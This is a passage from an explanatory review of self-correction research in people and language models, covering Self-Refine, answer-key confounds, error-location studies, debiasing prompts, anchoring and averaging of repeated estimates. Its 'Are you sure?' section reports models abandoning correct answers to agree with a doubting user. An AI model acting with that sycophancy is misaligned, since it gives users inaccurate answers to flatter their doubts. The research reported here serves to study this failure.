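An exam can also provide new information, since a later question may remind a student of the answer to an earlier one. Even so, the ratio of corrections to new errors was similar to that in the laboratory. Corrections outnumbered new errors by two to one in the exams. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, the ratio was about three to one on the stereotype problems and 1.7 to one on the logic problems.

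### Self-Refine and the answer key

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their own answers. In the best-known method, Self-Refine, a model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it, revises it, and repeats the cycle. Madaan and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported that the score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 on a test that requires a text to include a long list of given words.

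Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the feedback prompt in this comparison explained the task more fully than the draft prompt had. When they reran the test with the original prompts, Self-Refine raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the drafts scored 81.8, and Self-Refine's review lowered this to 75.1. Much of the apparent self-correction had therefore come from the fuller instructions in the feedback prompt.

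Two other methods, Reflexion and RCI, had relied on the answer key. The software checked each answer against it and prompted the model to revise only the wrong ones. Correct answers were never revised, so the break rate was zero by design, and the model never had to detect an error itself. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with and without the key.

| Model and questions | First answer | With the key | Unaided, one review | Unaided, two reviews |
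|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gain with the answer key may be weak evidence of reasoning. Each commonsense question has five options. If a program guessed again at random among the untried options whenever it was told it was wrong, it would fix half of its errors, on average, within two more attempts. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

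When models reviewed their answers without outside help, the loss in accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, initially got 62.0% of the arithmetic questions right. After one review, its accuracy fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. Every wording that Huang and colleagues tried lowered the accuracy of both models they tested it on, though GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave only one fewer correct answer per 200 questions.

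Each review also took two extra calls to the model, which the researchers could have used for two more attempts at the question. When they took the most common of three answers from another version of GPT-3.5, its arithmetic score rose from 76.7% to 82.5%. Voting this way removes some random errors without requiring the model to find a mistake.

### Finding the mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. Their totals alone can't distinguish this from an inability to correct errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's model PaLM 2. People marked the first wrong step in each, except in one task, where a program did most of the marking. In one chain, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite"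 out of the fourth step while alphabetizing four words, although its final list was correct.

Tyen and colleagues asked five models to name the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, so the task wasn't ambiguous. Having the models reason about each step separately didn't solve the problem, and they more often reported mistakes in chains that had none. The researchers suggest that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

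To test whether PaLM 2 could correct an answer once its first mistake had been located, the researchers kept the steps before the mistake, had the model rewrite the faulty step until it came out differently, and let it finish from there. Depending on the task, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, while restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22%.

Knowing the location of the error therefore helped PaLM 2 a great deal. But in every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the model had trouble correcting errors as well as finding them, and the second half of the paper's title overstates the result.

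Tyen and colleagues also show how much the method's net effect depends on how often the model is already right. In a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, the method corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right answers wrong. At those rates, a model that was right half the time would improve to 68.6%, while one that was right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% figure is uncertain because it is based on three of only 45 right answers.

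### "Are you sure?"

A user who asks "Are you sure?" is requesting a review but also seems to be expressing doubt. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models of the time in the FlipFlop experiment. Each model answered a question, received one of five challenges and gave a final answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell for all ten, by an average of about 17 percentage points.

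The models had some ability to notice errors. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.9. But because 88.4% of its first answers were right, it needed a ratio of at least 7.6 to avoid losing accuracy. Changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, and it would have regained only 3.5 points even if every wrong answer it changed had become right. The actual net loss was 6.4 points.

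Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The second wording adds a hint of what the user believes but no evidence about the question, so one would expect a smaller difference if the models had only been looking for mistakes. Much of the loss therefore probably came from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user.

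Laban and colleagues contrast this with exams, in which students usually gain by changing their answers. The two situations differ, however, because the students changed only a few answers they doubted, while the models were challenged on every answer, including those there was good reason to keep.

### Checking facts one at a time

In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification, a form of self-correction for factual claims. It replaces an open-ended critique with specific questions, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* notes.

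Suppose a user asks a model for three physicists born in Vienna. The model drafts an answer naming Erwin Schrödinger, Lise Meitner and Max Planck. It then writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Max Planck born?", and answers each one, ideally in a separate pass that doesn't include the draft. It answers that Planck was born in Kiel. Finally, it compares the answers with the draft and writes a new version without him.

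The separate pass matters because a draft that says Planck came from Vienna makes "Vienna" a likelier answer if the draft is part of the input. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites research on this effect, which its discoverers call snowballing. Once a model has stated something false, what it writes next often agrees with the false statement. In work by Hu, Hu and colleagues, small Qwen3 models likewise misstated many facts in the middle of their reasoning but got them right in isolation. The form of the question probably matters for the same reason, since "Was Max Planck born in Vienna?" puts the error back into the input.

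A mismatch between an answer and the draft shows that something is wrong and where, and the repair is often simple, such as deleting a name. But the method can't supply missing knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for Planck may repeat it in the separate pass, and the agreement will then look like confirmation. The model may also fail to ask about the false claim.

### Evidence from outside

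Outside evidence can help a model find errors that it can't find from its own knowledge. If a model writes a program and runs it, a failed test shows that there is an error, and the error message often gives the line. The model then only has to fix it. Tests are similar to the answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiment, except that programmers actually have tests. Passing them proves only that the program works on the cases tested.

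A search can provide a fact that the model never learned. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning halved GPT-5 mini's error rate when the model could search documents, but raised it when the model could not. A search can also return false or irrelevant pages, so the model still has to judge what it finds.

Feedback from another model is a weaker form of outside help, because the second model can be wrong too. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, compared this feedback with unaided review on questions about social stereotypes. Mistral-7B, a small model, at first gave the unbiased answer to 58.6% of questions about age. This rose to 87.0% when prompts told it to avoid bias and to 98.8% when a larger model commented on its answers. The larger model's feedback did better than the instruction alone on all eleven kinds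 of bias, though sometimes only slightly.

But an unaided chain of thought brought Mistral-7B to 99.3% on the age questions, slightly higher than with outside feedback. These questions also make self-correction look easy, because each one leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the right answer is always that nobody can tell. Almost any reminder not to rely on stereotypes pushes a model towards that answer. The result doesn't show how well the model would keep a right answer when the text does identify the person.

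### Other people's errors and one's own

Models of 2024 and 2025 were much better at correcting an error in a user's message than the same error in their own text. Tsui tested 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models. In one simple example, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the statement "The answer is 3" appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model corrected the error in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

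Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28.4% of its own. Since the errors were identical, missing knowledge can't explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

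Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the collections usually used to train ordinary models, at least half of the examples contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

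The experiment has two limitations. Every test contained an error, so it measured how often "Wait" led to a fix, but not how often it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. The researcher also inserted the errors. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, regardless of who seemed to have made them.

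#### Training models to correct themselves

If ordinary training data contains too few corrections, adding some should help. Tsui trained a model further on 5,306 examples of an error followed by its correction, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Laban and colleagues had earlier trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations containing challenges, which reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%.

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists work of this kind by Kumar and colleagues (2024) among the methods that improve self-correction. It also describes ReVISE, which trains a model to check its own work. ReVISE's developers found that repeated revision made the output worse under some conditions.

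Reasoning models already write checks such as "Wait, let me reconsider" in their chains of thought without being asked. These checks are useful only if they find the real problem.

#### Recovering from a bad start

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by inserting unhelpful passages into models' reasoning. They used five versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and questions in mathematics, science and programming. Some passages were empty rambling, while others answered an unrelated question, answered a slightly altered version of the question, or contained mistakes.

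When the researchers asked models whether these passages were useful, most models recognised the rambling and unrelated ones. They did badly at recognising passages with mistakes, often worse than they did at solving the question from scratch. When the researchers put the same passages at the start of a model's own reasoning, accuracy fell for every type, by up to 92% of its original level. The models didn't abandon the unrelated passages, even though most could recognise them when asked.

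The researchers read 30 failures of the largest model, each of which began with the first tenth of an unrelated passage. In 28 of them, the model continued with the wrong topic. In 29 of the 30, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but it checked only the details of its work and never whether it was answering the right question.

An added instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the planted passage with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, adding 15 to 34 points when the passage contained real mistakes or a full solution to an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half the accuracy they had without the planted text. "But wait" may have helped more because it comes where the model needs to change course, whereas the text that follows an instruction at the start can weaken its effect. These failures are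 probably more severe than those in ordinary use, where models rarely begin by answering someone else's question.

### Reviews by newer models

In more recent tests, unaided review works better when the model can check its answer against clear conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues had five models review their answers to several kinds of question. One kind gives a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", and asks which letters should be true and which false to make the formula true. A solution is hard to find when there are many letters, but easy to check by going through the brackets. The other two kinds in the table are difficult reasoning puzzles and expert-level exam questions, both multiple choice. The fix and break rates come from the published shares of changed answers.

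| Model | Questions | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Puzzles | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert questions | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Puzzles | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
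| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

Haiku's accuracy on the puzzles was 35% before the review. The review fixed 19.6% of the wrong answers and broke 37.9% of the right ones, so the formula for accuracy after a review gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.196 − 0.35 × 0.379 = 0.345. Accuracy barely changed because the review fixed nearly as many answers as it broke.

On the formulas, Haiku fixed 74% of its errors and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. If it had ignored its first answers and solved every formula again, it would have fixed about 76% of its errors but also got about 24% of its right answers wrong. The lack of new errors is the clearest sign that it checked its work. On the expert questions, Haiku kept only 23% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. It was almost answering afresh, so its small gain isn't evidence that it found mistakes.

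Haiku also revised too readily in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several words on the table. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models improved slightly, so the problem seems specific to Haiku with that prompt.

Stronger models may make errors that are harder to fix. Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose mistakes were deeper. Results from Stav and colleagues only partly support this. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed about 9% of its errors on puzzles without answer options, the lowest rate of the five models, but 25% on the multiple-choice puzzles, the second-highest rate.

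Zhang found that a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters improved from 79.5% to 86.0% on school arithmetic after reviewing its answers. It corrected 48% of its wrong answers and made 4% of its right answers wrong. It improved even though reasoning models usually do some checking before they first answer, which should leave fewer errors to correct in a review. Limits on the length of the model's reasoning may have contributed to the errors in its first answers, as they probably did for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

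Across Zhang's 29 models, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about short passages, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried five review prompts on the yes-or-no questions with 11 of the models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. With prompts that pushed harder for a switch, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

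Another approach is to review only some answers, as students do in exams. Zhang trained a small program to choose them from signs such as how confident the model had been. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the chosen ones raised it to 86.0%. But the program could also choose far too few answers. For Qwen3-Coder on questions about cause and effect, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the program left it unchanged. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the program was always tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

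## Arguing against one's own answer

Many reviews fail because the reviewer never notices anything wrong. A reviewer can argue against an answer without first noticing an error, by supposing that the answer is wrong, or that the opposite is true, and looking for reasons. If the reasons are good, the reviewer may change the answer or at least become less sure of it.

### "Be fair" and "consider the opposite"

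*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this approach with asking people to be fair. In an earlier experiment, Lord and colleagues had given strong supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies for and against the claim that it deters murder. Both groups thought the studies that agreed with them were better, and both ended up holding their original view more strongly.

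The 1984 experiment repeated this with two different instructions, which Stafford (2017) quotes in *How to overcome bias*. One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a judge or juror. They were as biased as people in the original experiment. The other group was told to consider the opposite, by asking at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue". They no longer favoured the studies that agreed with them, and their views didn't become more extreme.

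Stafford concludes that the participants already wanted to find the truth but lacked a method. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty reads that murders fell in states that introduced it, and objects that crime may have been falling anyway. The objection is reasonable, so a reader who is trying to be fair has no reason to drop it. But the reader might not have raised it if murders had risen, and the second instruction is to consider exactly that. Like the instructions to think logically, it gives the reader a test to apply.

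The experiment measured bias rather than accuracy because the researchers couldn't score opinions of the death penalty as right or wrong. Someone who holds all studies to the same standard can still reach a false conclusion. A second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair.

Arguing against a number can reduce anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against a suggested value, and the value then influenced their estimates less. Their explanation is that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that looking for objections counters this by bringing contrary knowledge to mind.

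Asking for too many objections can backfire. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) describes an experiment by Sanna and colleagues on hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome seem to have been predictable all along. People asked to think of many ways things could have turned out differently showed more of this bias than people asked for only a few. After the first two or three, alternatives usually become harder to think of, and people may take that difficulty as a sign that there are few good ones.

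### Guided reflection in diagnosis

Silvia Mamede and colleagues turned this kind of self-criticism into a procedure for doctors. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor does the same for one or more alternatives, then ranks all the diagnoses by likelihood.

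Several studies by Mamede and colleagues found that the procedure made diagnoses more accurate, especially in complex cases. It also helped when a recent case that looked similar but had a different cause had misled the doctors, or when a patient's disruptive behaviour had distracted them from the symptoms. In an earlier review, Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection improved diagnosis more consistently than the other methods they covered.

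Their own experiment then found no benefit. They gave four written cases to 186 medical students in Ireland. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind, while the other two groups worked through a reflection table that asked for either two or six alternatives to their first diagnosis.

| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
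|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows a gain of at most about four points over the control group. Reflection corrected 30 of the wrong diagnoses (roughly 13%) and spoiled 40 of the right ones (roughly 19%), so the students would have done slightly better to keep their first answers. Some students probably didn't write down a final diagnosis, which the scoring would have counted as an error, and this may explain some of the fall in accuracy. In the group asked for six alternatives, accuracy fell even though corrections and new errors were equal at 14 each.

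The last column suggests that the procedure failed when students had to choose among the diagnoses they had listed. Students who reflected had thought of the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 40%. A longer list is bound to contain the right diagnosis more often, but choosing it requires knowing which findings matter, and the table couldn't supply that knowledge.

This may be the main difference from the successful studies. A doctor who knows both diseases but has been misled by a similar recent case has a good chance of seeing the mistake after listing the findings that don't fit. The students had less knowledge, and nobody had steered them towards a wrong diagnosis beforehand. Mamede's procedure had also helped most with complex cases, while the students' cases were difficult but involved only one illness per patient. Lambe and colleagues also note that beginners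 tend to analyse cases anyway. The students could spend up to 15 minutes on each case, so the "first impressions" in the control group may have involved considerable thought.

The experiment was a weak test of whether too many alternatives do harm, because students asked for six gave only three on average, compared with 1.9 for those asked for two. The two groups' confidence changed by about the same amount.

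### The crowd within

The students had to choose one diagnosis from their lists, but someone estimating a quantity can average the first answer and the alternative.

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess facts such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Averaging improved accuracy about a tenth as much as a second opinion from another person would have when people guessed again immediately, and about a third as much when they waited three weeks. Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found the benefit again. Researchers call this effect the crowd within, because averaging many people's guesses also improves accuracy.

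Suppose that each of a person's guesses differs from the truth by a bias *B*, which is the same both times, plus noise. The noise averages zero and has variance σ², and the correlation between the noise in the first guess and the noise in the second is ρ. The mean squared error of a single guess is then

*B*² + σ²

The error of the average is *B* plus half the sum of the two noise terms. The variance of that half-sum is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4, or σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so the mean squared error of the average is

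*B*² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With *B* = 3, σ = 4 and ρ = 0.6, a single guess has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, and the average of two guesses has one of 9 + 12.8 = 21.8. If the two guesses were unrelated apart from the bias, ρwould be 0 and the error of the average would fall to 9 + 8 = 17. Averaging more guesses does not reduce the 9 that comes from the bias.

A second guess can therefore help more if its noise is less like that of the first or if it has a different bias. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that a delay makes the noise less alike because people forget their first guess and the knowledge they based it on. As an example of different biases, if the first guess tends to be 3 too high and the second 1 too low, the average is 1 too high. With the same noise, its mean squared error is 1 + 12.8 = 13.8.

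In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tested the effect of arguing against one's first guess. They asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Half of the students then estimated the dates again without further instructions. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and then give a second estimate.

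| First estimate averaged with | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person's estimate after arguing against the first | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The last column matters because averaging helps most when one estimate is too high and the other too low. It can help even when the second estimate is much worse than the first. If an event happened in 1800 and someone first says 1820, any second estimate between 1740 and 1820 gives an average closer to the truth than 1820. In the experiment, the second estimates were not reliably better than the first, so most of the gain came from combining them. Among the 50 students who argued against themselves, averaging improved accuracy for 36 and reduced it for 12.

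It is less clear that arguing caused the gain. The researchers had promised this group that only the better of the two estimates would count towards a prize, which encourages bold second guesses. To rule this out as the explanation, they gave 50 more people the same promise without the instruction, and the gain was only 0.7%. But they measured each person's gain by the median across the 40 questions, so anyone who repeated their first answer on more than half of the questions had a gain of zero, regardless of the rest. With measures that don't depend on how many answers people repeat, the difference between the two groups disappears. The instruction may therefore have worked mainly by getting people to change answers they would otherwise have repeated. The benefit of averaging itself is better supported. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight papers in support of it, the earliest from 1932.

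A smaller change to the question can also make people consult their memory twice. Herzog and Hertwig describe a study by Soll and Klayman (2004), in which people gave a range of years for an event such as Oscar Wilde's birth. Some people answered two separate questions, first giving a year they were 90% sure he was born after, then a year they were 90% sure he was born before. Their ranges were more realistic and better centred on the truth than those of people who gave the whole range at once.

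### Voting over several attempts

The nearest equivalent for a language model is a majority vote, which keeps the most frequent answer from several attempts at the same question. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced this method for chains of thought in 2022 and called it self-consistency. It raised the accuracy of models at the time by up to 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

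Suppose a question has two options and each attempt has a chance *p* of being right. Out of five independent attempts, at least three must be right for the vote to be right, which happens with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If a model has a 0.6 probability of answering a question correctly, the majority vote of five independent attempts is right with probability 0.68. This falls to 0.32 if the model's probability is 0.4. With 25 attempts, the figures are about 0.85 and 0.15. Voting makes the model give its usual answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the model favors the right answer on half of the questions and the wrong answer on the other half, by the same amount, voting doesn't change its overall accuracy.

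With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority, for example with 40% of the attempts if two wrong answers get 30% each. This may be one reason voting suits arithmetic, where mistakes tend to scatter over many numbers. Voting works less well on a puzzle with one tempting wrong answer, because the wrong attempts give the same answer.

Models have an advantage over people when they answer a question again, because they can do so without access to their first answer. A person usually remembers the first guess, which is why a delay of three weeks helps. If a model's earlier attempts are left out of the input, the random choices in one attempt don't affect the next, so the noise is uncorrelated. Whatever the attempts have in common then comes from the model and the wording of the question. This independence is lost when a model reviews its answer in the same conversation,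 because the first answer is part of the input.

### "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) proposes using the human technique on language models. ChatGPT-4o answers a question and is then asked, "Could you be wrong?" Hills's reasoning is that models learn about many biases and counterarguments in training, but their answers include them only when a prompt calls for them.

In one example, the model had to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. After the second prompt, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In another example, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented. Asked whether it could be wrong, it said that the disease appeared to be fictional. In the third, it explained the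 idea that too much choice makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied, but it left out the contrary evidence and mentioned the controversy only when challenged. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero.

Hills presents these as example conversations and doesn't measure accuracy. He got similar results when he ran each more than ten times and when he tried three other models. But all three conversations began with a flawed answer, so a model that replied "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would do equally well. The examples also can't show how often the prompt would make a model abandon a right answer, as the models of 2023 often did when asked the related question "Are you sure?"

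The first example is also a slightly unfair test of the model, because the prompt told it to assign every word and add no other text. The model's later explanation and the missing evidence about choice may both be useful to a reader even if the answer doesn't change. A user could have requested that evidence at the start.

### Prompts against particular biases

Controlled tests compare answers to the same questions with and without a debiasing prompt. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, built BiasBuster, a collection of 13,465 prompts for such tests. They also proposed a method called self-help, in which the model rewrites a prompt to remove anything that might bias it and then answers the new version. They report that self-help reduced biased answers without requiring examples for each bias.

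Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*. In their method, self-adaptive debiasing, the model checks the prompt sentence by sentence, names the type of bias in any suspicious sentence, rewrites the prompt, and repeats these steps until it finds nothing more. They tested it by adding a misleading sentence to each question. For availability bias, they wrote that 70% of the answers in the set were the wrong option for that question. For bandwagon bias, they wrote that most people preferred the wrong option. For loss aversion, they threatened severe punishment for choosing the right option if it turned out to be a mistake. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 yes-or-no legal questions in each setting.

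| Method | Availability | Bandwagon | Loss aversion | Several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 52% | 85% | 54% | 9% |
| Think step by step | 59% | 76% | 75% | 40% |
| Warning about bias | 65% | 89% | 70% | 33% |
| Self-help | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| Self-adaptive debiasing | 93% | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Rewriting the prompt worked far better than a warning or step-by-step reasoning, but the benefit depended on the model. GPT-3.5's average accuracy on the legal questions was 55.8% without either method, 48.3% with self-help, and 84.6% with self-adaptive debiasing.

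These gains have little to do with arguing against an answer, because the model removes the misleading sentence before it answers. It is also debatable whether following such a sentence is a bias. If 70% of the answers really were "no", an unsure model would be right to lean towards "no". Someone who is punished only for wrongly choosing "yes" has a good reason to avoid that answer. Deleting these sentences helps when they are misleading, but it might also remove a true base rate that the model needs.

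#### Different biases, different results

The effect of a debiasing prompt varies widely with the bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models on four families of bias. Debiasing had the largest effect on the tendency to pick the first option, which the models did 78% of the time when chance would give 37%. It raised a score for ignoring the order of the options by 40.5 points. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on questions that invite social stereotypes but fell by 4.4 points on questions about judgment, which include anchoring and base rates.

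The comparison probably exaggerates the benefits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect as the score with a neutral prompt minus the score with a prompt that brings out the bias. Part of the 40.5 points may therefore come from the biasing prompt lowering the score, just as hurrying one group of people makes a slower group look good by comparison.

The prompts used in a later part of the study suggest why judgment is harder. The prompt about order tells the model to judge each option on its merits regardless of position, which is all it needs to do. The prompt about judgment says that earlier examples are a poor guide to the future and that rules of thumb can lead to errors, but it doesn't specify how far to move an estimate away from an anchor.

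#### Anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared several instructions on anchoring alone. Some of their anchors were part of the question. For example, the model had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before estimating the number. They measured the pull of these anchors as

(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

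Some anchors were unrelated numbers, such as a slot machine result shown before a question about the weight of a pelican. The anchoring score is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if its score exceeded 0.4 and the difference in estimates was statistically significant. The table gives the share of anchored questions for two small models.

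| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, related | Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated | Qwen2.5-7B, related | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Refine the answer in a second turn | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Set a standard, then rethink | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Telling the models to think carefully didn't help, and letting them refine their answers mostly made things worse. Having the model first set out a standard for its thinking and then answer by it worked best, halving Llama's anchoring on related numbers. With unrelated numbers, the same instruction seemed to do harm. That may be partly because the measure for these questions counts any large change in the answer, whether or not it is towards the anchor, so an instruction that makes answers more variable would raise the figure. With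 only 60 related and 40 unrelated questions, the smaller differences in the table could also be chance.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on management decisions in 30 short scenarios. Each scenario was given with and without a feature meant to trigger one of six biases. Anchors moved the models' answers by an average of 16% of the answer scale. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce this or any of the other biases, though most of the models could be tested over only a narrow range of reasoning amounts. GPT-5.1, for instance, used about 117 reasoning tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

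An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was 1.5% of the scale, less than a tenth of the anchor's effect, and with so few scenarios it could be chance (p = 0.057). Mussweiler and colleagues gave their experts a much stronger instruction, to say what was wrong with the number, which Kraishan didn't test.

Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly went in the same direction in the models as in people. People tend to avoid risks when a choice is framed as a gain and take them when it is framed as a loss. In the framing scenarios, the models shifted in the opposite direction by about a third of the scale. A prompt that warns such a model against the usual human error could push it further from a consistent answer. Kraishan therefore recommends measuring the direction of each bias in the model before trying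 to correct it.

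## When reasoning defends the first answer

People seldom argue against their own answers unless someone asks them to. More often they use extra thinking time to support the answer they already have. For example, someone with a slow internet connection may suspect the router, examine it but not the laptop, take a flickering light as proof, and stop looking. Their first guess determines which evidence they look for, how much weight they give it, and when they stop. If the fault is in the laptop, spending more time this way will only make them surer of the wrong answer.

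Belief entrenchment is a tendency for further reasoning to push a belief in the direction it already leaned, whatever the evidence. It makes the belief stronger, whereas failing to notice an error only leaves the belief unchanged. In people, psychologists have mostly studied it as part of motivated reasoning, where the person has a personal stake in the conclusion, such as loyalty to a political party.

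### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment, which later led to the "consider the opposite" instruction. The researchers chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then read about the method, the criticisms and the replies to them. After each stage, they rated the change in their attitude on a scale from −8 to 8.

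Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020). The table shows the average change participants reported. Positive numbers mean more support for the death penalty.

| Experiment | Study they read | Supporters, result only | Supporters, full details | Opponents, result only | Opponents, full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
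| 1979 | Finds deterrence | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| 1979 | Finds no deterrence | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
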